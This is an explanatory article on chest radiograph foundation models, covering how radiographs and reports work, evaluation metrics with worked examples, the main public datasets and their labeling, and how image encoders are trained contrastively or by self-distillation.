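# Foundation models for chest radiographs: benchmarks, clinical performance and differences between hospitals

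## Chest radiographs, reports and foundation models

Foundation models for chest radiographs are large neural networks pretrained on big collections of chest X-rays, often with the radiologists' written reports, and then adapted to particular tasks such as detecting a collapsed lung or drafting a report. The chest radiograph is the most common X-ray examination in medicine, and hospital archives give developers plenty of these images to train on, each stored with its report. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), who present a report-writing model from Microsoft in *MAIRA-2*, cite a worsening shortage of radiologists and delays in care as reasons for having software write a first draft.

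A model can score well on a public test set but fail at a different hospital, or score well without using the image. Much of the research in this field examines these two problems. To follow it, readers need to know something about how radiographs are taken, what radiologists write about them, and how researchers score a model's answers.

### What a chest radiograph shows

A chest radiograph is a projection image, made by passing X-rays through the chest onto a detector. Air in the lungs lets most of the X-rays through and looks dark, while bone, fluid, the heart and metal absorb more and look pale. Structures along the path of a ray overlap in the image, so a rib or collarbone can hide a small nodule or be mistaken for one. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography* lists this overlap as an inherent problem of the technique.

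Under the same guideline, a standard examination consists of two views of a standing patient who has breathed in fully. For the posteroanterior (PA) view, the beam passes through the patient from the back to a detector at the front. This frontal image shows both lungs, the outline of the heart, the diaphragm and the ribs. Radiologists use it to look for findings such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse), pleural effusion (fluid in the same space), consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

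According to the review *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*, the lateral view shows the spaces behind the breastbone and heart and the deep recesses at the back of the lungs, which are hidden on the frontal view. It can also reveal smaller amounts of pleural fluid. About 75 mL is enough to blunt the angle between the diaphragm and chest wall on a lateral image, compared with about 200 mL on a frontal (PA) image. A model that receives only the frontal image may therefore lack evidence that the radiologist had.

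Many hospital patients cannot stand, so a technologist brings a portable machine to the bed, puts the detector behind the patient's back and takes an anteroposterior (AP) view, with the beam entering from the front. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* recommends portable imaging for critically ill patients, for checking the position of tubes and catheters, and for finding a pneumothorax after a procedure.

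The heart looks larger on an AP image than on a PA image of the same person. Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać (2021), in *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*, give three reasons. The heart lies near the front of the chest, so in the AP view it is farther from the detector and casts a wider shadow. The X-ray source is usually closer than the 180 to 200 cm used for a PA image, which adds magnification. Very sick patients often cannot take or hold a deep breath, which makes the chest measurement unreliable. The common rule of thumb that a cardiothoracic ratio above 0.5 suggests an enlarged heart therefore applies only to PA images. This ratio is the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest.

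The view also correlates with how ill the patient is. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, compared the labels on AP and PA images in ChestX-ray14, a public American dataset. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a consolidation label were 3.27 times as high on AP images, and the odds of a cardiomegaly label were 1.19 times as high. Magnification could explain the difference in cardiomegaly but can hardly explain the one in consolidation, which more likely reflects the sicker patients who get bedside imaging. Yayan had no measure of severity to separate the two explanations. Either way, the type of view alone predicts some of the labels in such a dataset.

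### From the image to the report

A radiologist usually reads a chest radiograph alongside the clinical indication that comes with the request (the symptoms, known illnesses or a question from the treating doctor) and compares it with any earlier images. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format for the written report. The findings section describes what the radiologist sees. The impression gives a diagnosis where possible, or a list of candidate diagnoses otherwise, and any follow-up the radiologist advises.

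Suppose the request reads "new central line, pneumothorax?". Under findings, the radiologist might note the position of the catheter tip, that the lungs are clear and that there is no pneumothorax. The impression might simply say "catheter in good position, no complication". The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) calls for explicit negatives such as "no pneumothorax" when the doctor wants to rule something out. What a report mentions therefore depends partly on the request, and a model given the image without the request has to infer what was asked.

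Reports also vary with the writer. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways reports differ without any real change in clinical meaning. Some radiologists list every normal structure, while others write only "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality". A cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55 in one report may be "mild cardiomegaly" in another. Comparisons with earlier images may appear under findings, impression or both. Two correct reports on the same image can therefore share very few words, which is a problem when researchers score a machine's draft by its resemblance to a human one.

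Some researchers would rather standardise the reports. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025) uses a format with fixed anatomical headings and an impression ranked by clinical importance, and leaves out all references to earlier examinations. This suits a model that receives only the current image, but it removes comparisons that radiologists routinely use, since whether a shadow is new or has been there for years can change what it means. Bannur and colleagues instead gave MAIRA-2 the current frontal image, the lateral view, the previous frontal image and report, and the indication.

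### Foundation models and their tasks

A foundation model, by the usual definition, is "any model that is trained on broad data" and that developers can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The definition comes from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, and the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) adopts it. The first stage, training on broad data, is called pretraining and mostly uses no hand-made labels. For instance, the network might learn to fill in hidden parts of an image or to match images with their reports.

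The image encoder is a network that turns an image into numbers, which researchers call features or embeddings. MAIRA-2's encoder, for example, divides an image of 518 by 518 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces one list of numbers for each of the 1,369 patches. Another component, in the simplest case a small classifier, must then convert these features into an answer that a doctor can use.

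A vision-language model takes images and text as input. Some only score how well an image matches a piece of text, so a user can compare the scores for "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". Others feed the image features into a language model, which writes text. *Chest X-ray Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into models for images alone and models for images with language. General-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude are vision-language models, while developers train specialist models mainly on medical images or on chest radiographs.

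Zero-shot use means giving the model a task without any training examples of it, typically by typing an instruction. In linear probing, researchers leave the encoder unchanged and train one simple layer on top of its features with labelled images. Fine-tuning changes some or all of the model's parameters. According to *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, changing all of them typically gives the best results on the task at hand, but requires more computing power and enough labelled data. If a study compares a general-purpose model used zero-shot with a specialist model trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same task, the result reflects this difference in preparation as well as differences between the models themselves.

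Researchers mostly set these models three tasks:

- **Classifying findings:** the model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer for each item on a fixed list.
- **Answering questions:** the user asks something in ordinary language, such as whether a feeding tube ends in the stomach.
- **Drafting reports:** the model writes the findings section, and sometimes the impression.

Early chest X-ray models learned from a fixed list of labels. In 2017 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14, with labels for 14 findings, and a Stanford group used it to train CheXNet, a network that detected pneumonia and, in an extended version, the other 13 findings. ChestX-ray14 is still one of the two most widely used public datasets for testing models, according to *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (2025). Models such as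 BioViL and CheXzero, which appeared from 2022, learned from pairs of images and reports and so did not need a fixed list of labels. ELIXR then linked chest X-ray features to a large language model, while RAD-DINO, RayDINO and EVA-X learned from images without reports, according to *From Adults to Children* (2026). In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a DeepHealth product built on a foundation model that marks suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the product as reportedly one of the first of its kind.

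### Scoring yes-or-no answers

Pneumothorax appears in 5% of the images in both ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, a large Boston dataset, according to the count in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026). At that rate, 50 of 1,000 chest radiographs would show one. Suppose an imaginary detector finds 40 of those 50 and raises 95 false alarms. We can compare it with a program that ignores the image and always answers "no".

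| | Detector | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, answer "yes" (true positives) | 40 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax, answer "no" (false negatives) | 10 | 50 |
| No pneumothorax, answer "yes" (false positives) | 95 | 0 |
| No pneumothorax, answer "no" (true negatives) | 855 | 950 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 50% |
| Precision | 30% | undefined |
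| F1 | 0.43 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The useless program scores best on this measure because 950 of the 1,000 images are negative. Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of real pneumothoraces that the model flags (40 of 50). Specificity is the share of images without a pneumothorax that it does not flag (855 of 950). Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Giving the same answer for every image always scores 50% on it. For example, always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

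Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40 of 135. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors: 80 / (80 + 95 + 10) = 0.43. The 855 correct negatives are not included in the calculation.

Most classifiers give each image a score, and all of these figures depend on the threshold chosen for calling an image positive. A lower threshold catches more pneumothoraces but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity), and the area under it equals the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about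 0.5. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of positive and negative images, so an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the positive image scores higher in 42,750 of them, if there are no ties.

The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. Its chance level equals the share of positive images, which is 0.05 in the example, so an AUPRC of 0.40 is eight times the chance level.

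Because this chance level changes, comparisons between datasets can be misleading. In CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, pneumothorax accounts for 10% of images instead of 5%. On 1,000 images with 100 pneumothoraces, the same detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would produce 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Precision rises from 30% to 47% and F1 from 0.43 to 0.59, although the detector is no better. AUROC doesn't change with the share of positives in this way, which is one reason researchers report it so often.

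AUROC is also limited because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gives every pneumothorax 0.9 and every other image 0.8 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would flag every image. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends reporting AUROC with a calibration plot, which shows whether, for example, about 20% of the images with a predicted risk of 20% are positive. It also recommends a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, which weighs the cases found against the false alarms. It criticizes accuracy and F1 because, at most clinically relevant thresholds, a model with distorted probabilities can score better on either measure than a model with correct ones.

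### Internal and external validation

How to interpret any score also depends on where the test images came from. In internal validation, researchers test on images from the same institutions that supplied the training data. They should at least divide the data by patient, as Bannur and colleagues did, because many patients have several radiographs, and images of the same chest could otherwise appear in both the training and test sets. Even then, both sets reflect the same machines, mix of patients and reporting habits.

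External validation tests a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. For a foundation model, training data includes the data used for pretraining as well as for fine-tuning. If the developer doesn't disclose this data, outsiders can't be sure that a public dataset is external to the model.

The difference between a model's internal and external scores reflects both how well the model transfers and how hard each test is. Bannur and colleagues trained MAIRA-2 on MIMIC-CXR, on the Spanish dataset PadChest and on private data from several US hospitals, and used IU-Xray, a dataset from Indiana University, only for testing. The radiologist's report supported 52.9% of the sentences that the model wrote on MIMIC-CXR and 71% on IU-Xray. Nearly 89% of the MIMIC-CXR test cases came with an earlier examination and none of the IU-Xray cases did, so the MIMIC-CXR reports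 probably describe sicker patients and are harder to match. To separate transfer from test difficulty, researchers need to test a second model on the same external images, ideally one trained at that hospital.

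## Where the images and labels come from

Researchers train and test most chest radiograph models on a few public collections of images from hospital archives. The people who prepared each collection chose which patients to include, altered the image files to protect privacy, and usually used software to turn the written reports into labels. These choices affect what a model learns and what its scores mean.

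### The main collections

| Collection | Country | Institutions | Images | Patients | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | United States | 1 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Software, from reports |
| CheXpert | United States | 1 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Software, from reports; radiologists for validation and test sets |
| CheXpert Plus | United States | 1 (same as CheXpert) | 223,228 (187,711 studies) | 64,725 | Software, from reports |
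| MIMIC-CXR | United States | 1 | 377,110 (227,835 studies) | 65,379 | Software, from reports |
| PadChest | Spain | 1 | 160,861 or 168,861 (109,931 studies) | 67,625 | Mostly software, from reports |
| VinDr-CXR | Vietnam | 2 | 18,000 | Not released | Radiologists, from images |
| BRAX | Brazil | 1 | 40,967 | 18,442 | Software, from reports |
| ReXGradient-160K | United States | 79 sites | 273,004 (160,000 studies) | 109,487 | Software, from reports |
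| TAIX-Ray | Germany | 1 | 215,381 | 47,724 | Severity grades from the reporting radiologist |

A study here means one examination, with a single report and one or more images. The counts for PadChest and BRAX come from a comparison in *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), which gives two different totals for PadChest images.

If we count CheXpert and CheXpert Plus as one, six of the eight collections each come from a single institution, and together they hold about 80% of the images. About 69% of the images are American. That share would be 82% without TAIX-Ray, which Truhn, Geiger and colleagues (2026) described only in April 2026, in *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*. Individual models can depend just as heavily on these sources. ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR supplied 79% of the training images for *CXR-LLaVA*, a model that interprets chest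 radiographs in words. According to *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, the documentation of RAD-DINO lists the same three collections and PadChest as pretraining data, so none of the four can serve as an external test for that model.

*ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) is the exception, with images from 79 sites in three US health systems. The paper on ReXVQA, a set of questions about radiographs from the same source, reports four health systems for a slightly larger set of studies. Zhang and colleagues keep a further 10,000 studies as a private test set, which may explain the difference. The data came from Gradient Health, a company that two of the authors founded.

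### From the archive to the image file

The first step in exporting the data is choosing the patients. For *MIMIC-CXR*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) identified everyone who had a chest radiograph in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016, then exported all of these patients' chest radiographs from those years. The dataset therefore excludes people who attended only as outpatients. TAIX-Ray contains only bedside AP images from intensive care in Aachen. Truhn and colleagues also had to drop 28,163 studies that had no image and 1,281 that lacked a report, a date or other required information. Where a study contained several images and they couldn't tell which one the radiologist had assessed, they removed the whole study.

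De-identification comes next, and it alters the images as well as the text. Some X-ray machines write the patient's name or date of birth into the picture, and nobody can recover the pixels underneath. Johnson and colleagues used software to find such text and cover anything suspicious with a black box. Other text stayed, including some that named the ward, such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). A model could use a ward name as a shortcut, since the ward is a clue to how ill the patient is. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem on a simpler task in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. They trained networks to recognize a radiograph's projection, and the network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate once they removed the text.

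Datasets usually keep dates only in shifted form. MIMIC-CXR moves each patient's first year of admission to a random year between 2100 and 2200. This preserves the order of a patient's examinations but not the season or the day of the week, so nobody can study, for example, how a model performs during a flu epidemic. In the reports, Johnson and colleagues replaced names, dates and other identifying details with three underscores. Chambon and colleagues instead used invented names and dates, so that any real ones their software had missed would be hard to spot. Their software and 25 to 30 annotators processed about 854,000 identifying details over a year. A model that learns to write from these reports is also trained on the underscores or the invented dates.

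Hospitals store radiographs in the DICOM format, which holds the pixel values together with data on the patient, the machine and the exposure. Most computer vision software expects an ordinary picture file. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe one way to convert the images in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. They rescaled each image to 256 levels of gray, inverted it if the file stored the grays in reverse, and applied histogram equalization, which shifts the pixel values until each level occurs about equally often. They then saved it as a JPEG, a format that discards some detail to save space. The conversion improves contrast but loses the original relation between pixel value and X-ray absorption. A radiologist at a workstation can adjust the gray scale to see detail in a dark or pale region, while a model given the JPEG has to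 work with the converted version.

Researchers disagree about how much to standardize images. DICOM files can include a look-up table for adjusting the grays, and Selby and colleagues found that applying it made images from different manufacturers more alike. Truhn and colleagues left out the tables meant for display, because these often depend on the manufacturer, and saved the original values as 16-bit files. Users can then choose their own normalization, but differences between machines remain in the pixels, and a model could learn them. Two collections may therefore look different partly because of the conversion software. If a model does worse on the second collection, the conversion may be a cause as well as the change of hospital.

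Shrinking images removes fine detail. Under their data use agreement, Zhang and colleagues reduced the images in ReXGradient-160K to 25% of their original width and height, which leaves one sixteenth of the pixels. The standard files in TAIX-Ray measure 512 pixels on the longer side, though the full-size images are also available. If that side spans 43 cm, each pixel covers about 0.8 mm, so the thin line at the edge of a slightly collapsed lung may blur or vanish while the image is still labeled "pneumothorax".

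An image's metadata can also be wrong. Technologists enter much of it by hand, and *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes errors and gaps as frequent. In data from several countries, Selby and colleagues found that the field describing an image series named the projection in only 56.5% of cases. In 2.9% of those, relying on the field would have mislabeled a lateral view as frontal.

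### From the report to the label

Researchers pair images with text by linking each study to its report. The report covers all the images in the study, so a frontal image may get a label for fluid that the radiologist could see only on the lateral view. Reports can also be incomplete. Nearly all of the 187,711 reports in CheXpert Plus contain an impression, but only 47,328 have a findings section, so only about a quarter can be used to train a model to write findings. For ReXGradient-160K, Zhang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to divide the reports into sections, which can introduce further errors.

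The most influential program for turning reports into labels comes from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019). It searches each report's impression for phrases that radiologists have listed for 14 categories, such as edema or support devices. It then uses rules about the surrounding words to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. The program labels a finding positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if any mention is uncertain and none is positive, and negative if every mention is negative. It leaves the label blank if the impression doesn't mention the finding.

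The phrase "cannot exclude pneumothorax" can lead to a negative, uncertain or positive label for the same image. A program with a rule that "exclude" plus a finding means the finding is absent would label it negative. Irvin and colleagues' program looks for "cannot exclude" first, so it labels the phrase uncertain. Anyone training a yes-or-no classifier must then decide how to treat that label. In *RTEX*, a system for ranking and captioning radiographs, researchers counted every uncertain label as positive.

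The handling of uncertain labels matters most for pneumonia, which radiologists often can't confirm from the image alone. CheXpert has 4,576 training studies with a positive pneumonia label and 15,658 with an uncertain one. Counting the uncertain ones as positive raises the share of studies labeled with pneumonia from 2.4% to 10.8%. MIMIC-CXR also has more uncertain pneumonia labels (17,789) than positive ones (15,769).

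Irvin and colleagues tried several rules for handling uncertain labels, and none was best for every finding. For atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), a model trained with uncertain labels as positive reached an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.811 with uncertain labels as negative. For consolidation, treating uncertain labels as negative gave the higher score, 0.932 against 0.899, although that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this pattern to reports, which often say that findings "may represent atelectasis versus consolidation". The program marks both as uncertain, but when radiologists reviewed such images, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not.

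The labeling software leaves a label blank when the report doesn't mention the finding, and researchers commonly treat blank labels as negative. In CheXpert Plus, the software found an explicit statement that atelectasis was absent for only 0.6% of the images, and no mention of it for 69%. Because radiologists write reports partly to answer the referring doctor's question, they may have seen atelectasis in some of that 69% but had no reason to mention it.

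The last step is to divide the data by patient. In ReXGradient-160K, the patients in the training, validation and public test sets add up to the total of 109,487, so no patient appears twice. Dividing by patient prevents leakage but doesn't guarantee a representative test set. The MIMIC-CXR-JPG test set consists of the 293 patients with at least one report that a radiologist had labeled by hand, and Johnson and colleagues chose those reports to include enough of every finding. As a result, 89% of studies in the test set show a finding, compared with 77% in the training set.

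### Readers, reports and software

A label can be wrong because radiologists disagree about the image, the report omits or misstates something, or the software extracts the wrong label from the report. Each problem has a different remedy.

Irvin and colleagues describe a radiograph on which a board-certified radiologist saw signs of pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue), while two other radiologists had marked edema as absent or unlikely. For their test set, they used the majority vote of five radiologists, which reduces the effect of individual errors but can't settle cases where the image is ambiguous.

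Chambon and colleagues compared the labels that several programs extracted from reports with two sets of expert readings, one by radiologists who saw only the reports and one by radiologists who saw only the images. The best labels reached an F1 of 0.93 against the readings of the reports, averaged over the 14 categories. Against the readings of the images, no set of labels scored above 0.44, and the set that had scored 0.93 scored 0.34. The programs had therefore extracted most of what the radiologists wrote, but the reports often differed from what other radiologists saw on the images.

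I would be wrong to put all of this gap down to bad reports.

 

Some of the mismatch between the report labels and radiologists' readings of the images reflects disagreement between readers, and some comes from counting every uncertain label as positive. The image test had only 154 studies, so the scores for rare categories depend on a few cases. Irvin and colleagues got a more favorable result for five common findings. If every uncertain label is assumed to be right, the report labels agreed with the expert panel about as well as individual radiologists did on most of the five.

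Extraction errors depend on where the reports come from. On 1,000 Stanford reports, Irvin and colleagues' program identified uncertain mentions of pneumonia with an F1 of 0.82. When Johnson and colleagues ran the same program on 687 reports from Boston that a radiologist had labeled by hand, the F1 was 0.47. The program still found nearly all mentions of pneumonia, with an F1 of 0.96, so its errors were mainly in classifying how sure the radiologist was. The two samples differ in their mix of findings, but the program's rules probably also fit Stanford's phrasing better, since Irvin and colleagues developed them there. Some extracted labels also contradict each other. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* excludes 22 MIMIC-CXR images that were labeled both "no finding" and positive for a finding.

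Large language models may reduce this third kind of error. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that such models can now produce accurate, uniform labels from reports without custom training for each task. Bonn University Hospital (2025) announced a study by Nowak and colleagues in which open-weight models were competitive with GPT-4o at extracting chest findings. Hospitals can run open-weight models on their own computers. Language models still can't recover findings that the radiologist didn't write down.

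Noisy labels measurably worsen a neural network's performance. Truhn and colleagues cite a study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, in which cleaner labels raised the network's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.93.

### One word, several meanings

Even a correctly extracted label may mean something different in another collection. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and laboratory tests as well as images. Irvin and colleagues used the pneumonia label in CheXpert for images that suggested infection as the main diagnosis. An image of a patient with proven pneumonia could therefore lack the label if the radiologist wrote only "opacity in the right lower lobe".

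Researchers use these terms loosely, as the Aachen archive shows. The TAIX-Ray form has an item for "pulmonary opacities", meaning pale areas in the lung from any cause. *An Ordinal Regression Framework for a Deep Learning Based Severity Assessment* (2024) calls what appears to be the same item "pneumonic infiltrates", and *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* calls it "pneumonia". A reader who compares pneumonia scores across papers could easily mistake a model that detects pale areas for one that detects infection.

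The ChestX-ray14 label "infiltration" can refer to almost anything that makes lung tissue look denser, including fluid, pus and cells. CheXpert has no such label, and the nearest match could be lung opacity, consolidation, edema or pneumonia, depending on the image.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers*, combined seven public datasets with 1.2 million radiographs and used CheXpert's 14 categories for all of them. PadChest alone has 193 labels, 174 for radiological findings and 19 for diagnoses, according to *Advancements in Medical Radiology Through Multimodal Machine Learning*. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues worked with a clinical expert to match each label by hand, and recorded categories without a counterpart as missing. This is more careful than treating them as negative, but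 reducing PadChest's labels to 14 categories loses their finer distinctions.

Collections that share a list of labels can still differ in how often each label applies. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert both use the same 14 categories, but "no finding" applies to 33% of studies in MIMIC-CXR and 9% in CheXpert. Support devices appear in 29% of MIMIC-CXR studies and 56% of CheXpert studies. The labels reflect differences in the two hospitals' patients and probably in how their radiologists write reports.

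### What careful labeling adds

The labels in VinDr-CXR come directly from radiologists rather than from reports. According to *VinDr-CXR* (2020), 17 radiologists with at least eight years of experience marked 22 kinds of local finding with boxes and recorded six diagnoses. Three of them independently labeled each training image, and a consensus of five determined the labels for each test image. Researchers can use the boxes to check whether a model has located a finding as well as named it. *PadChest-GR* (2024) adds locations by hand to sentences from a subset of PadChest. Labeling by hand is slow, which helps explain why VinDr-CXR has only 18,000 images while MIMIC-CXR has 377,110.

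Truhn and colleagues reduced the effort of labeling by collecting labels during routine work. In Aachen, 134 radiologists filled in a form that asked about heart size, congestion, effusion, opacities and atelectasis, with separate entries for the left and right side where relevant. For most items they chose one of five grades: none, questionable, mild, moderate or severe. Software only had to recognize these fixed terms, which is much simpler than interpreting a free-text report. However, only one radiologist graded each image, and the grades may reflect laboratory results and CT scans that the radiologist had seen but that a model would not be given.

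With graded labels, researchers also have to choose which grades count as positive. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) counts "questionable" as positive.

The rule in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation* counts 65% of the images in TAIX-Ray as showing a left pleural effusion. Counting only effusions that are at least mild lowers the share to 50%.

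Some collections include data on patients and equipment. CheXpert Plus includes age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance type and body mass index, along with details of the machine and exposure. ReXGradient-160K lists the manufacturer and the institution. Researchers can use this data to check whether a model does worse on one machine or in one group of patients.

### Who is missing

Most patients in these collections are adults. PadChest-GR excludes children, and the median age in TAIX-Ray is 68. ReXGradient-160K has more young patients, with about 17% aged 0 to 20, but that group includes both newborns and young adults. VinDr-PCXR is a separate Vietnamese dataset of children's radiographs. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* uses 9,125 of its images, taken at one obstetric and pediatric hospital.

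Only one of the eight collections, VinDr-CXR, comes from Asia, and it supplies about 1% of the images. None comes from Africa, although Johnson and colleagues cite Rwanda, where 11 radiologists served 12 million people in 2015, to show why automated reading could help.

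## How image encoders are trained

Developers train an image encoder by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a numerical penalty for poor performance on a chosen task. Hospital archives contain three kinds of material for such a task: written reports, the images themselves and labels. The choice of material affects which details of a radiograph remain in the encoder's features.

### Matching images with reports

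Contrastive learning trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. The encoders turn an image and a report into lists of numbers of equal length, and the cosine similarity between the lists measures how well the image and report match. OpenAI trained CLIP this way on 400 million images with captions from the web. CheXzero started from CLIP and continued training on about 377,000 radiographs and their reports from MIMIC-CXR.

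At each step, the software draws a batch of N image-report pairs and computes the similarity s between every image and every report. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is for image i:

$$L_i = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the image's own report among all N reports in the batch. A lower temperature τ makes this probability more sensitive to differences in similarity. CLIP-style training also computes the loss in the other direction, from each report to all the images, and averages the two losses.

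In a batch of three image-report pairs, an image showing a right pneumothorax might have a similarity of 0.8 with its own report and 0.5 and 0.3 with the other two. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.1 gives 8, 5 and 3, whose exponentials are about 2,981, 148 and 20. The image's own report therefore gets a probability of 2,981 / 3,149 = 0.947. The loss is −ln 0.947, or about 0.055, so the model has little left to learn from this image.

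Now suppose the second report, about a different patient, also describes a pneumothorax on the right, so its similarity to the image is 0.78. Its exponential rises to about 2,441, the probability of the image's own report falls to 0.548, and the loss rises to about 0.60. InfoNCE counts every report except the image's own as a mismatch, even one that describes the image correctly. Researchers call such a report a false negative (in a different sense from a missed finding). Training pushes the image away from every other report in proportion to the probability the model gives that report. The second report's probability rises from 0.047 to 0.449, so training pushes the image away from a correct description more than nine times as hard as before.

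Such near-duplicates are common in radiology. About a third of the studies in MIMIC-CXR are labelled "no finding", so a batch of 256 would contain around 84 of them, many with almost the same report. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point to another problem in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*. If thousands of healthy chests share one stock phrase, an encoder that matches images to text may give them all similar features and lose the anatomical differences between patients. The lateral view also adds noise, because it shares a report with the frontal view but may not show the reported findings.

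Some newer models, including CheXagent and MedSigLIP, use a variant called SigLIP. It scores each image-report pair separately as a match or a mismatch instead of comparing the reports in a batch against each other. Another report that describes the same finding still counts as a mismatch, so SigLIP doesn't remove false negatives.

A big practical advantage of contrastive training is that it allows zero-shot use. A user can type in a new finding without retraining the model, although the model may not have learned what that finding looks like. For example, if CheXzero gave an image a similarity of 0.6 with "pneumothorax" and 0.5 with "no pneumothorax", the predicted probability of a pneumothorax at a temperature of 0.1 would be 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.

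### Adding descriptions of disease

MedKLIP (2023) and MAVL (2024) use structured information instead of the whole report. MedKLIP breaks each report into triplets of a finding, its location and whether it is present, such as "pneumothorax, right apex, present". It then replaces the finding's name with a description from a medical knowledge base, such as "air in the pleural space" for pneumothorax. Another network compares each description with patches of the image and predicts whether the finding is present and where. Two patients with a pneumothorax both count as positive for the same description, which prevents the kind of false negative in the worked example.

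MAVL's developers split each disease into visual aspects, such as opacity, shape and location, with the help of a large language model and medical experts. The network matches the image with each aspect and then combines the matches. Users can therefore describe a new disease using aspects that appeared in training. MAVL has one output component for diseases in its training data and a separate contrastive component for new ones.

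Both methods depend on the quality of the text they add. If the software misreads "no pneumothorax", MedKLIP learns from a wrong triplet. A description that fits a textbook case may also be a poor match for a faint one.

### Learning from images alone

Pérez-García and colleagues at Microsoft trained the encoder RAD-DINO without reports or labels. They used self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network, which is a slowly changing copy of the student. The method comes from DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder that Meta trained on 142 million images. The student and teacher are both vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and update the features of each patch using those of all the others.

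Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration*, used the same method for a similar encoder, CheXFound, and give detailed settings. A training step runs as follows:

1. The software cuts two large and eight small crops from a radiograph, for example 512 and 144 pixels wide, and alters them slightly.
2. The teacher processes the large crops. The student processes the small ones and has to produce the same summary of the image as the teacher. A crop of one lung base must therefore lead to features that fit the whole chest.
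3. The software hides between 10% and 50% of the patches in the student's copy of a large crop. The teacher sees all of them, and the student has to predict the teacher's features for the hidden ones.
4. The two errors are added together, with the second weighted three times as heavily, and the software adjusts the student to reduce the total.
5. The teacher moves a small step toward the student. Its new parameters are 99.4% of its old ones plus 0.6% of the student's.

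With these numbers, each student's contribution to the teacher halves about every 115 steps, so the teacher is effectively an average of recent students and gives a steadier target than the latest student would.

The two networks could also reach a perfect score by giving every image the same features. To prevent this, DINOv2 processes the outputs of the student and teacher differently and adds a penalty that spreads the features of different images apart.

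Pérez-García and colleagues started from DINOv2's parameters and trained the encoder for another 60,000 steps on 838,000 radiographs, with 640 images per step, or about 46 passes through the collection. They used larger crops and less blurring than the original method because recognizing many findings depends on seeing fine texture and the surrounding area.

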